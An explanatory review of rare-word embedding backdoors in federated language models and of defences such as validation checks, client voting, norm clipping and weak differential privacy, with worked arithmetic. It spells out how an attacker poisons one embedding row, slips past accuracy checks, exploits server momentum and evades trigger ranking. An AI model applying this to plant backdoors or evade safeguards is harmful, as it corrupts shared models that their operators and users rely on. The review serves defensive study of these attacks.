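# Defences against rare-word embedding backdoors in federated language models: which have worked and which have not

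## How a rare word can carry a backdoor through federated training

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters. The server combines the changes from many clients and sends the improved model back to them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type on a phone is good material for training a language model, but much of it is too private to upload.

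Because the server never sees the data, it also cannot check how a client arrived at its changes. A malicious client can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that leaves the model normal on ordinary inputs but produces an output of the attacker's choice whenever the input contains a certain signal, called the trigger. In a language model the trigger can be a single word. If almost nobody uses that word, the attacker can plant the backdoor by altering only the few hundred numbers that represent the word inside the model, an attack called rare embedding poisoning. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (Yoo and Kwak, 2022) brought this attack into federated learning, using a news recommender as its example. Once the backdoor is in place, anyone who knows the trigger can upload an article containing it, and the system will recommend the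 article whatever its topic.

Defences include testing each client's model on held-out data, limiting how far one client can move the shared model, and removing suspicious words from text before the model reads it. Researchers designed and tested many of the server-side methods on image models. A backdoor stored in one word's representation differs from the attacks they were considering, starting with what happens in a single round of training.

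### One round, and what a malicious client controls

At the start of each round, the server sends the current global model to a random subset of the clients. Each chosen client trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which is the difference between the trained model and the one it received. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the global model, and begins the next round. McMahan and colleagues named this procedure federated averaging. They use only a fraction of the clients in each round because their experiments showed diminishing returns from adding more, so any given client, honest or not, may miss most rounds.

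With equal weight for every client, the rule is

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \eta \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(L_t^i - G_{t-1}\right)$$

where $G_{t-1}$ is the global model at the start of round $t$, $L_t^i$ is client $i$'s model after local training, $m$ is the number of clients in the round and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, which scales the step. (The original algorithm weights each client by the number of examples it holds.) The averaging step is the aggregation rule, and several of the defences consist of replacing it with something harder to manipulate.

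In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the client's training text, for instance by adding mislabelled examples that contain the trigger, and the client's software trains on that text as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training itself and can send any update. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced model poisoning. It assumes that the attacker controls the compromised client's data, training procedure and settings such as the learning rate, can edit the parameters before submitting them, and can change tactics from round to round. The attacker does not control the aggregation rule or the training of honest clients.

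Model poisoning, in which the attacker controls a client's training, can require far fewer malicious participants than data poisoning, in which the attacker controls only the training data. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 malicious participants to reach 50% backdoor success by model poisoning and 400 by data poisoning. Their backdoor made the model complete certain sentences with a chosen word and did not depend on a rare trigger, so the ratio may differ for rare-word backdoors. Yoo and Kwak's rare embedding poisoning is also model poisoning. The malicious client first trains honestly on the main task, then changes only the trigger word's embedding. Someone who can only add text to an honest client's dataset cannot confine the change to that embedding. Many deployments also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows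 the server only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot inspect individual updates.

### Why the word should be rare

A language model turns text into numbers using a large table, the embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. A word's row is called its embedding. The model looks up the row for each item in the text, and the rest of the network works from those rows. *Dim-Krum* (Zhang, Su and Sun, 2022) used a vocabulary of 25,000 words with 300 numbers each, so one word's embedding made up 300 of the table's 7.5 million numbers.

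The model never reads the embedding row of a word that is absent from the text, so an attacker can put any values there without changing the output on that text. During training, a row that no example uses has no effect on the error, so its gradient (the direction in which training would move it) is zero. McMahan and colleagues described a related privacy problem. In a simple model that takes word counts as its input, the non-zero entries in a client's gradient reveal exactly which words its user typed, because the entries for all other words are zero.

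Attackers used rare-word triggers before anyone tried them in federated learning. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) studied an attacker who publishes a tampered language model for others to download and adapt to their own tasks. They avoided common words because unrelated text would trigger a backdoor on a word like "the" and expose it, and the victim's own training would overwrite it. Rare words avoid both problems because they seldom appear in text, so their embeddings get close to zero gradient. Their triggers were short fragments such as "cf", "mn" and "bb". On SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, inserting "cf" into one scathing sentence raised the model's confidence that the sentence was positive from 0.10% to 100%.

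Kurita and colleagues still retrained the whole model. *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) showed that changing one row of the embedding table was enough. In tests on BERT, a widely used language model from Google, this attack succeeded on 100% of SST-2 sentences containing the trigger and left accuracy on ordinary inputs (clean accuracy) unchanged at 92.55%. Retraining every parameter on poisoned data also succeeded on 100% but lowered clean accuracy to 91.51%. The gap widened when the attacker had only general text and no film reviews like those in SST-2. The single-row attack's results stayed the same, while full retraining succeeded on 81.54% and lowered clean accuracy to 62.39%.

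Yang and colleagues rescaled the poisoned row to its original length, so a search for unusually large rows would not have found it. They then trained the poisoned model for three more passes on clean data, and the backdoor still worked 98.33% to 100% of the time in the four combinations of datasets they tried. This makes federated learning look vulnerable, because it consists largely of further clean training by other people.

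Yoo and Kwak argue that honest clients rarely encounter the trigger word, so their updates to its embedding row are nearly zero. Averaging on the server shrinks the poisoned change, because it is one contribution among several, but the honest updates do not counteract it. Attackers usually lack this advantage, because when they alter parameters that every client uses, they have to outweigh the honest clients' updates to those parameters round after round.

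One comparison supports this explanation. When the attacker trained the entire embedding matrix on the backdoor task, it had far more parameters to adjust. Clean accuracy dropped significantly, as expected, but the backdoor also did worse. The researchers think a backdoor spread across many rows depends on rows that honest clients change, so averaging breaks it up.

The backdoor can still fade between rounds in which the attacker takes part, because the poisoned row's values suit the network as it was when the attacker computed them, and honest training keeps changing the rest of the network. Yoo and Kwak's gradient ensembling fits the row to several global models at once, including ones the attacker received in earlier rounds, so that it keeps working as the network changes. This raised the final success rate in all five of their settings, by between 0.9 and 9.7 percentage points.

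### Dilution and momentum: a worked example

The claim that averaging merely shrinks the poisoned change deserves some arithmetic, because the shrinkage can turn out to be temporary.

Suppose the attacker sends an update that would move one coordinate of the trigger's row by 0.8, and nine honest clients in the same round send zero for that coordinate. With a server learning rate of 1, that coordinate of the global model changes by the average, 0.8 / 10 = 0.08. This is a tenth of the intended change and may well be too little to flip any prediction.

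Many servers, however, add momentum, a weighted sum of past updates, to the average before applying it. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, recommend it because it steadies training when clients hold very different data. In each round, the server multiplies its stored velocity $v$ by a factor $\beta$, adds the new average, and moves the model by the result. Yoo and Kwak set $\beta = 0.9$ for their text classification runs.

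Now follow the 0.08. In the attacker's round the coordinate moves by 0.08. In the next round the attacker is absent and every client sends zero, but nine tenths of the velocity remains, and the coordinate moves by another 0.072, then by 0.0648, and so on. After $n$ rounds, counting the attacker's own, the total is

$$0.08\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 0.8\,(1 - 0.9^{\,n})$$

The change reaches 0.33 after five rounds, 0.52 after ten and 0.70 after twenty, and approaches a limit of 0.08 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.8. At that limit, momentum fully offsets the tenfold dilution by the honest majority. Hsu and colleagues express the same amplification as an effective learning rate of $\eta / (1 - \beta)$.

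This calculation is illustrative; none of the studies measured it. It assumes that the new average enters the velocity at full strength. In the damped variant, which first multiplies each new average by $1 - \beta$, the total would never exceed 0.08. The calculation also assumes that no honest client's data contains the trigger, since such a client would push the row back. This is nearly true for a rare word's row, but not for ordinary parameters. If the server detects the attack a round late, the velocity already contains most of it.

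Without momentum, an attacker can achieve much the same result by participating in every round. If it aims for the same final value each time, plain averaging over ten clients closes a tenth of the remaining gap per round. After 30 rounds, the coordinate has moved by about 0.77, compared with the intended 0.8. Rare participation with momentum and constant participation without it match the two sets of experiments that supply most of the numbers on defences.

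### The two test designs

Yoo and Kwak's paper first appeared in April 2022, and Zhang and colleagues' in October 2022. Both teams tested the rare-word attack against a range of defences, but under quite different conditions.

| | Yoo and Kwak | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First published | April 2022 | October 2022 |
| Model | DistilBERT, a compressed BERT | Small convolutional text network |
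| Datasets | 20Newsgroups, SST-2 | SST-2, IMDB, Amazon, AgNews |
| Clients | 100, ten sampled per round | 10, all present in every round |
| Attacker share of all clients | 1% (20Newsgroups), 0.5% (SST-2) | 10% |
| Client data | Non-IID labels | IID by default |
| Rounds | 50 (20Newsgroups), 100 (SST-2) | 30 |
| Server momentum | 0.9 | None under plain averaging |

20Newsgroups is a set of online posts sorted into twenty topics. IMDB contains film reviews, Amazon contains product reviews, and AgNews contains news items in four categories. IID data means that every client's examples come from the same distribution. Yoo and Kwak made their clients' data differ by drawing each client's mix of labels from a Dirichlet distribution, as Hsu and colleagues describe. A single parameter controls how much the mixes differ. At very high values all clients have the same mix, and near zero each client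 holds only one class. Yoo and Kwak used values of 1, 5 and 10 for 20Newsgroups and 5 and 10 for SST-2.

An attacker's share of the clients in a round does not show how often it takes part. In Zhang and colleagues' design, one client in ten is malicious and takes part in all 30 rounds. Yoo and Kwak's attacker also makes up a tenth of any round it joins, but it seldom joins. With ten clients per round and an attacker share of 1%, it is expected to appear once every ten rounds, or five times in a 50-round run. At 0.5%, it is expected once every twenty rounds, or five times in a 100-round run.

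For their main comparisons, Yoo and Kwak had a single attacker appear at the expected interval rather than at random. This reduces the variation between runs and lets them simulate attacker shares that 100 clients could not otherwise represent, such as 0.5%, which would be half a client. For the defence experiments they switched to random sampling, which is closer to real use but noisier. Zhang and colleagues made each of the ten clients the attacker in turn and averaged the ten runs.

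Yoo and Kwak inserted three trigger words near the start of each 20Newsgroups post and one word anywhere in an SST-2 sentence. They found that more triggers made the backdoor stronger in federated training, even where one trigger was enough for complete success in centralised training.

### What the attack achieves with no defence

Success here means the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output, which Yoo and Kwak call backdoor accuracy. Even a model with no backdoor scores above zero, because some of its mistakes match the attacker's chosen label. Yang and colleagues measured 8.96% on SST-2 and 8.58% on IMDB for BERT models with no backdoor. A defence that reduces the rate to around 10% on two-way sentiment tasks may therefore have removed the backdoor completely, and the floor is probably higher for a less accurate model.

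Zhang and colleagues report that the rare-word attack, which they label EP, had an average success rate of 99.40% across their four datasets under plain federated averaging. Clean accuracy was 87.60%, against 87.58% without an attacker, so monitoring ordinary performance alone would not have revealed the attack. The success rate was 99.96% when a recurrent network, an older design that reads text in sequence, replaced the convolutional one.

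Yoo and Kwak report success rates nearly as high for an attacker that uses gradient ensembling and appears five times. On SST-2, the final success rate was 98.2% in one setting and 99.1% in the other. On 20Newsgroups, it ranged from 86.9% to 98.4% and was highest where the clients' data differed most. Clean accuracy was almost the same as in unpoisoned runs.

They then lowered the attacker share and lengthened the runs, to 100 rounds for 20Newsgroups and 200 for SST-2. On 20Newsgroups, they judged that the backdoor still worked adequately at a share of 0.3%. On SST-2, its success rate stayed over 90% at a share of 0.1%. At that share the attacker takes part about once in a hundred rounds, so it sent roughly two of the two thousand updates the server received. SST-2 is an easy target, with short sentences and only two possible answers, so the result may be due as much to the dataset as to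 the attack.

Backdooring text generation took more attackers. Yoo and Kwak also trained BART, a text-generation model, to write news headlines, and tried to make it output one fabricated headline whenever the triggers appeared. The model reproduced the headline word for word in 63% of cases with an attacker share of 3%, and in 85% with a share of 5%.

The two figures, over 90% and 99.40%, are not directly comparable, because one comes from an attacker who had a hundredth of the other attacker's share of clients and targeted a model already pretrained on English. Both show that plain averaging offers almost no protection, and this is the baseline for judging any defence.

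These remain the main tests of this attack, although they are four years old and used models that were small even in 2022. Federated backdoor research on language has since moved towards other methods. *SDBA* (Choe, Park and colleagues, 2024), which attacked GPT-2 and T5 by poisoning selected layers and parameters, still described work on language tasks as limited. The survey *Federated Large Language Models* (2025) continues to list both the single-row attack and its federated version among the threats to these systems.

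Yoo and Kwak give two reasons for caution in generalising their results. They assume that the attacker fully controls a client's training, which is a strong assumption, and they did not examine how an attacker would get that control. Real systems may also have more than 10,000 clients. With one attacker among 10,000 clients and ten clients sampled per round, the attacker would take part in one round in a thousand on average, and neither study tested an attacker that rare.

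## Checking each client's model on validation data

A server that receives individual updates can test each one before averaging it in. It adds the update to the current global model, measures the resulting model's accuracy on labelled text it has set aside, and discards the update if the accuracy is too low. This is a reasonable defence because poisoning often damages a model's performance on its main task.

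Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, defined this test, accuracy checking, as a comparison between two models. One is client $i$'s own model, $L_t^i$. The other, $G_t^{-i}$, is the global model the server would get by combining every update except client $i$'s. If $A$ stands for accuracy on the validation set, the server accepts the update when

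$$A(G_t^{-i}) - A(L_t^i) < \gamma_t$$

where $\gamma_t$ is a threshold that the server chooses and can change from round to round. A large threshold lets more malicious updates through, while a small one rejects honest clients whose data happen to be unusual.

Bhagoji and colleagues tried three attacks against a check that rejects a client's update unless its model's validation accuracy is within 10 points of the global model's. They used small pictures of clothing and ten clients, one of which was malicious and wanted the global model to label one particular sandal as a sneaker. In the first attack, the malicious client trained only on that goal and multiplied its update by ten to cancel the averaging. Its model's accuracy was never within 10 points of the global model's, so the check would have rejected every update. In the second, it also trained on ordinary images and passed in 10 of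 15 rounds. In the third, it alternated between the two goals, with more steps on the ordinary images, and its accuracy stayed close enough to the global model's to pass.

These attackers had to work to keep their accuracy up. An attacker who changes only a rare word's embedding does not.

### Why the score does not change

Suppose a client trains honestly and then alters only the embedding of "cf". A text classifier uses that embedding only when "cf" is in the input. On a validation set without the word, the poisoned model therefore has the same accuracy, loss and confidence in each answer as the honest model the client would otherwise have sent, so no threshold on these measures can separate the two.

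A few chance occurrences of the trigger in the validation data would do little to expose the backdoor. On a balanced two-label task, about half the sentences containing the trigger already have the attacker's label, so the backdoor causes errors only on the other half. Even if the backdoor always works, the trigger would have to appear in more than 20% of the validation sentences to lower accuracy by over 10 points. To exceed a 1-point threshold, it would still have to appear in more than 2% of them, or more than ten sentences in a set of 500, and words like "cf" are far rarer than that.

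Some models that generate text are an exception because they also use the embedding table to score every vocabulary entry as a possible next word. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a next-word predictor of this kind on Reddit posts for *BackFed*, a benchmark suite for federated backdoors. In such a model, changing the row for "cf" also changes the score of "cf" as an output, which slightly shifts the probabilities for every input. The effect on accuracy is probably small unless the model starts predicting "cf" where it should not.

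Yoo and Kwak concluded from their experiments that accuracy checking cannot detect rare embedding poisoning. They compared the clean accuracy of whole training runs with and without the attacker, and found no statistically significant difference on 20Newsgroups or SST-2. This is weaker evidence than checking each client's model, which they did not do, because averaging with nine honest updates could hide a drop in one client's accuracy. But as described above, the attack leaves a classifier's outputs unchanged on text without the trigger, so its accuracy cannot drop on validation data that lacks the trigger.

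Their comparison also shows that the check can catch attacks that lower clean accuracy, as the attack on the entire embedding matrix did on 20Newsgroups. In their implementation of an attack that scales up a poisoned update to replace the global model, DistilBERT learned neither the main task nor the backdoor.

Scaled updates sometimes do less damage than this. Dao and colleagues used them to plant a trigger sentence in ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, which they had trained to classify tweets by sentiment. The global model's accuracy fell by more than 3 points when the attack began and then gradually recovered, while the backdoor's success rate stayed above 95%. A 10-point limit on the accuracy drop might well have missed the attack.

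### Comparing errors class by class

A backdoor might leave overall accuracy unchanged but still change which mistakes a model makes. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) has clients use their own data to check for such changes. In each round, ten randomly chosen clients receive the new global model and about twenty earlier ones that the server accepted. For every class, a client measures how often each model mislabels examples of that class and how often it wrongly assigns other examples to it. The client calculates how these error rates changed from each model to the next, and votes to reject the newest model if the latest change is an outlier compared with the earlier ones. If enough clients vote to reject, the server returns to the previous model. Because this procedure examines only global models, it works with secure aggregation.

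Andreina and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a backdoor that made the model label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. With a history of twenty models and five votes needed for rejection, the clients and server together rejected every poisoned model and fewer than 5% of the clean ones. None of the validating clients had images of such cars, so the method must have detected the backdoor's side effects on ordinary images.

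They also tried an attacker who knew about the defence and adjusted its update until the model made no suspicious errors on the attacker's own clean images. The clients and server together still caught these updates, because the attacker could not predict how its model would behave on other people's data. An attacker using a rare word does not have this problem. If it knows that other people seldom use the word, it can be sure that their error rates will stay the same in every class.

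BaFFLe can reveal the trigger only if some validators have labelled text containing it. Many clients' texts together cover more words than one server's validation set, but the voting rule cancels most of this advantage. If one client in a hundred has the trigger word in its data, the chance that at least five of ten random validators have it is about one in 40 million. Requiring fewer votes would raise that chance but also cause more false alarms.

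Andreina and colleagues say they tailored the error comparison to semantic backdoors, in which the trigger is a natural feature of the input, such as a striped background. They conjecture that the same voting scheme could use other checks instead. They ran their experiments on photographs and handwritten characters, not on text.

### Asking other clients to measure the loss

Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) also use clients as validators in *FLShield*, because they consider it often impractical for a server to hold clean data that represents its clients. Their validators measure the change in loss for each class. Loss is more sensitive than accuracy because it changes when a model becomes less confident, even if its answers stay the same.

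A malicious validator might reconstruct training data from a client's raw update, so the server first blends each update with others that point in a similar direction, or averages clusters of similar updates, and sends out the results. It discards validators' reports that look like outliers, scores each blended model by its performance on its worst class, and keeps the top half. It then clips the updates behind those models to limit their size and averages them.

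FLShield performed well on the attacks it was built for. In a CIFAR-10 test by Kabir and colleagues, 40% of clients were malicious, and each planted one piece of a backdoor trigger. The attack's success rate was 66.27% under plain averaging and below 2% under both versions of FLShield. Their experiments used three image datasets and one table of loan records, so the results do not cover text either.

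Loss is the more sensitive measure, but it doesn't help against a rare-word trigger, because the loss on sentences without the trigger is also unchanged. The malicious client's rank would depend only on its honest training, so it would have roughly an even chance of landing in the top half. When it did, the server would average its update with about four others instead of nine, doubling its weight. Setting aside the clipping, this would make up for the rounds in which the client was excluded, so the attacker's average influence would not fall.

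Validators with sentences containing the trigger could expose the backdoor if the correct labels differed from the attacker's. But they would be testing a weakened backdoor, because mixing in honest updates shrinks the change to the trigger's embedding row.

### Planting a backdoor to find another

In BackdoorIndicator (Li and Dai, 2024), the server plants its own backdoor. Before sending out the global model, it trains the model to give chosen labels to out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the clients' data. When the clients return their models, the server measures how well each one still gives those labels and flags any client whose model scores above a threshold for some class. *Coward* (2025), which proposes an alternative, says this works because a later backdoor with the same target label can preserve the earlier one.

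Rare embedding poisoning should not produce this signal. The malicious client's training on the main task affects the server's backdoor just as an honest client's would. Changing the embedding of the attacker's trigger afterwards does not affect the model's output on the server's test inputs unless they contain that trigger.

The method also raises many false alarms. In image tests by Dao and colleagues, it flagged 99.1% of clients in rounds where none was malicious. On CIFAR-10 it caught between 67% and 100% of malicious updates, depending on the attack, but only 11% to 14% of the updates it flagged were malicious. Flagging every update would have given about 15%, because a tenth of all clients were malicious and this measurement covered only rounds that included at least one of them.

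*Coward* traces the problem to the out-of-distribution inputs. Models tend to favour some classes on unfamiliar data, and planting the server's backdoor strengthens that tendency. This analysis also used images. Dao and colleagues attacked two text models but report no results for defences on them.

### Inserting rare words into the validation text

All these methods would work better if the validation text contained the trigger. The server does not know which word the attacker chose, but it has the full vocabulary and could try every entry. The analysis below is based on reasoning and arithmetic, not experimental results.

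The server would insert one candidate word into each of a set of correctly classified sentences and run the model again. An ordinary word should change few predictions, but a trigger should push almost all of them towards a single label. Some legitimate words, such as "awful" in a film review, also have a strong effect. The server could identify most of these words by repeating the test on an earlier global model, where "awful" would already have that effect and a newly planted trigger would not.

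Trying everything is expensive. With a vocabulary of 30,000 entries, about the size of DistilBERT's, and 500 validation sentences, one model requires

$$30{,}000 \times 500 = 15{,}000{,}000$$

forward passes, meaning runs of the model on one sentence. At an assumed speed of 1,000 sentences per second, this takes a little over four hours. Checking ten clients takes ten times as long, and the server would have to do it every round.

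Fewer sentences might be enough, because the backdoor is stronger in the malicious client's own model than it is after averaging. Yoo and Kwak measured it in that model and found success rates of nearly 100% for most ways of inserting the trigger. Twenty sentences with a mix of labels should reveal a backdoor that strong, which reduces the work to 600,000 passes per model. The server should put the candidate word near the beginning of each sentence, because Yoo and Kwak found that triggers work best there.

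The update itself offers a bigger saving. For each word $w$, the server can calculate how far the client moved that word's embedding,

$$d_w = \lVert E_w^{\text{client}} - E_w^{\text{global}} \rVert$$

and test only the words with the largest values. Testing the top 100 on all 500 sentences takes 50,000 passes, or 50 seconds at the same assumed speed. An attacker who rescales the poisoned row to its original length does not escape this ranking, because $d_w$ also measures changes of direction. If the new row is at right angles to the old one and equally long, $d_w$ is about 1.4 times that length.

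Common words could push the trigger out of the top 100, since honest training changes their embedding rows too. To prevent this, the server could rank only words that are rare in general text. Yoo and Kwak chose their triggers similarly, taking the two-character tokens that were least frequent in a collection of Wikipedia articles. Honest clients will sometimes change a rare word's row, for instance because they often write an unusual surname. Inserting the word into validation sentences would usually clear these clients, because a surname should not give every sentence the same label.

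Triggers made of several words are harder to find. A vocabulary of 30,000 contains about 450 million pairs, and testing them all on 500 sentences would take 225 billion passes. The 100 highest-ranked words form only 4,950 pairs, which need about 2.5 million passes. If the attacker poisoned three rows and the backdoor responds only when all three words are present, the same shortlist gives 161,700 combinations and needs about 81 million passes. Inserting several shortlisted words at once would take fewer passes, but a sentence full of stray words may change label for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

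The attacker could also evade the ranking by moving the row a short distance in each of many rounds, keeping $d_w$ below the values for other rare words. The server could respond by measuring the change from a global model several rounds old, so that small steps in the same direction add up.

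## Clipping updates and adding noise

A server can also set aside the question of which client is malicious and limit how far any one client can move the model. The usual method is norm clipping. The server computes the norm of each update, meaning its length as a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers), and scales down any update $u$ that is longer than a bound $d$:

$$u \leftarrow u \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{d}{\lVert u \rVert}\right)$$

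Shorter updates pass unchanged. A longer one keeps its direction, because the server multiplies every number in it by the same factor.

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) proposed clipping as a defence against backdoors: the server scales down any update whose norm exceeds a bound. A server could instead discard those updates. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the bound will keep updates just within it, so clipping and discarding are equivalent against such an attacker.

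### What clipping does to a poisoned row

Take a bound of $d = 0.5$ and a malicious client that trains honestly and then changes the trigger's embedding row. The honest change and the trigger change affect different numbers in the update, so their lengths combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle. If the honest part has length 0.4 and the trigger part 0.3, the whole update has length

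$$\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.5$$

and passes untouched.

Now suppose the honest part has length 0.5 and the trigger part 1.2. The update has length 1.3, so the server multiplies it by 0.5 / 1.3, or about 0.385. This shrinks the trigger part to about 0.46 and the honest part to about 0.19. The attacker loses most of its honest training, which it does not need, while the trigger part is still almost as long as the limit of 0.5 allows.

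Clipping limits the total length of an update, regardless of how the change is distributed, but a change of a given length alters each affected parameter much more when it is confined to one embedding row than when it is spread across the network. DistilBERT has about 66 million parameters, of which 768 make up one embedding row. An update of length 0.5 spread evenly over the whole model changes each parameter by about 0.00006. An update of length 0.46 spread evenly over one row changes each parameter in that row by about 0.017, some 270 times as much.

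### The attacks clipping was designed for

Clipping works well against attackers who scale up their updates to cancel the averaging. Sun and colleagues tested it on digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. Knowing the bound, it trained a model very close to the global one and multiplied the difference by about 30 before sending it. When the bound limited an update's length to 3, the poisoned model could differ from the global model by only 0.1 before scaling.

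With an attacker in every round, clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 stopped the backdoor, but a maximum of 5 did not. Clipping at 3 had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, since in most rounds nine tenths of the honest updates were shorter than 2.

In their test, honest clients could hold correctly labelled copies of the same 7s that the attacker targeted, and training on them helped to undo the backdoor. This is less likely in a rare-word attack, because honest clients have almost no text containing "cf". Sun and colleagues also warned that an attacker who takes part in several rounds might find a better way to work within a bound.

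Yoo and Kwak tested clipping partly because Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that simple defences are enough for federated learning in production. In that paper's comparison on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, a model trained with clipping reached 86.6% accuracy, the same as with plain averaging. When 1% of clients were malicious, attacks on the robust aggregation rules the paper evaluated lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point in most settings.

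Those attacks were untargeted, meaning that they tried to make the model worse on all inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues excluded backdoors from their analysis. *RoFL* (2021) found that untargeted attacks succeed only under a much larger clipping bound than targeted ones do, so a bound that protects a model's general accuracy may still allow a backdoor to succeed.

Their argument about scale is more relevant. They note that controlling 25% of the clients of a keyboard app with a billion installations would take 250 million phones, and their main result for model poisoning assumes that the attacker controls 0.01% of clients. Yoo and Kwak tested the rare-word attack with a share of at least 0.1%, which is ten times as large.

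### Results against the rare-word attack

Yoo and Kwak reasoned that no operator would accept a worse model for the sake of a defence, so they first looked for the tightest clipping bound that did not lower clean accuracy. On 20Newsgroups this was 0.5. At that bound, clipping mildly disrupted the backdoor during training, but the backdoor's final success rate was nearly the same as without clipping. Tighter bounds weakened the backdoor further but also lowered clean accuracy.

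The same bound of 0.5 worked better against data poisoning, in which the malicious client mixed examples containing the triggers into its training batches and trained the whole model on them. The backdoor did fairly well without a defence and clearly worse with clipping. Yoo and Kwak explain that poisoning all the parameters moves the model far from its starting point, so the server scales the update down heavily. An attacker who controls the training avoids this by changing only the trigger's row in the embedding matrix.

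The pattern of a disrupted start and a strong finish fits simple arithmetic. With ten clients per round, an update clipped to 0.5 moves the trigger's row by at most 0.05. Without server momentum, five appearances in a 50-round run move it by at most 0.25 in total. With the server momentum of 0.9 that Yoo and Kwak used, the row could move by up to 2.1 by the end of the run if the attacker appears in rounds 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 and always pushes in the same direction. Clipping limits the size of each update, but the row can still move a long way over many rounds if no other client changes it.

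This suggests that clipping would protect better in a short training run, or when the attacker takes part only once. Neither Yoo and Kwak nor Zhang and colleagues tested those cases.

### Clipping on other text backdoors

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) repeated the digit experiment and added two text tasks. In one, a recurrent network learned to predict the next word in Reddit comments from 51,548 users, and the attacker made it complete three sentences about London with chosen words. In the other, a similar network classified tweets by sentiment, and the attacker made it label any tweet containing "I feel great" as negative. One attacker took part in every round. The last column of the table gives results for clipping with added random noise, a step explained below.

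| Task | Success with no defence | With clipping | With clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 88% | 37% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 90% | 26% | 14% |
| Reddit next-word prediction | 78–83% | 60–70% | 55–60% |
| Tweet sentiment | 95% | 43% | 35% |

The clipping bounds differ between tasks, so the rows are not a controlled comparison. On the digit task, tightening the bound from 5 to 3 lowered the backdoor's success rate to 7%. Still, the text backdoors survived better than the image ones, even though their triggers are common words that honest users also type, so a backdoor triggered by a rare word should be even harder to remove.

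Clipping did not change accuracy on either text task. When attackers made up 5% of all Reddit participants, it lowered the attack's success rate from 76–82% to 56–63%, which still left a usable backdoor.

### Choosing a different limit

Tying the bound to the updates themselves helps against some attacks. In *RoFL*'s tests, none of its three model-poisoning strategies succeeded when the limit was 1.5 times the median length of the updates. A rare-word attacker would still have room. If its honest part is as long as the median update, the trigger part can be

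$$\sqrt{1.5^2 - 1^2} \approx 1.12$$

times that length before clipping begins.

*RoFL* also reports that a limit on the largest single number in an update can stop standard backdoor attacks. This looks like a better match for rare embedding poisoning, which packs large changes into a few numbers. Yoo and Kwak's honest clients used an optimiser that moves each parameter by roughly 0.00005 per training step at most. If a client takes 20 steps, few of its parameters should move by more than about 0.001. Capping every number at 0.001 would limit the change in a 768-number row to

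$$0.001 \times \sqrt{768} \approx 0.028$$

compared with up to 0.5 under the ordinary bound. The attacker could respond by using more trigger words or appearing more often, and a client with many more training steps would need a looser cap. This calculation is illustrative. Neither of the two studies of the rare-word attack tried such a limit.

All these limits require the server to measure each client's update, or some proof of its size when encryption hides it.

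### Weak differential privacy

Differential privacy is a formal limit on how much one person's data can affect the output of an algorithm. In the version that protects whole clients, a training procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two collections of data $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one client and any set of possible results $S$,

$$P[M(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D_2) \in S] + \delta$$

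where $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. When $\varepsilon$ is small, someone looking at the trained model can hardly tell whether a particular client took part. A server can achieve this by clipping the updates, averaging them, and adding random noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The noise has to be large compared with what one clipped update contributes.

Such a guarantee would also restrain an attacker, because removing any one client, including a malicious one, would barely change the model. But the noise needed for strong privacy can ruin the model. Sun and colleagues therefore kept the two steps but used much less noise, choosing an amount that stopped attacks in their experiments. This approach is called weak differential privacy. On the handwritten digits, adding the noise suppressed the backdoor under a bound of 5, which had failed by itself.

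Naseri and colleagues explain that each round of differentially private training reveals a little more about the clients, and that under the simplest accounting the values of $\varepsilon$ add up. Fifty rounds at $\varepsilon = 1$ give a total of 50. That guarantee is useless because it allows the probability of a result to differ by a factor of up to $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, depending on whether one client took part.

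In practice the noise is often too small to give even $\varepsilon = 1$ in a single round. Yoo and Kwak could add noise with a standard deviation of at most 0.0005 without lowering clean accuracy. If the server also clips updates to length 0.5 and averages ten of them, one client can shift the average by up to 0.05, a hundred times the noise's standard deviation in that direction. Anyone who knew the client's update could recognise it in the average almost with certainty.

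### Why the noise leaves the backdoor in place

The noise added in weak differential privacy neither hides a client nor cancels a backdoor. Yoo and Kwak found this defence less effective than clipping against rare embedding poisoning. Doubling the noise to 0.001 noticeably harmed the main task, but the attack still succeeded about 75% of the time.

Suppose the server adds independent noise of 0.0005 to every number of the averaged update in each of 50 rounds, with no server momentum. Some of the noise cancels out over time, so its typical size grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Along the one direction in which the attacker pushed the trigger's row, the noise adds up to about

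$$0.0005 \times \sqrt{50} \approx 0.0035$$

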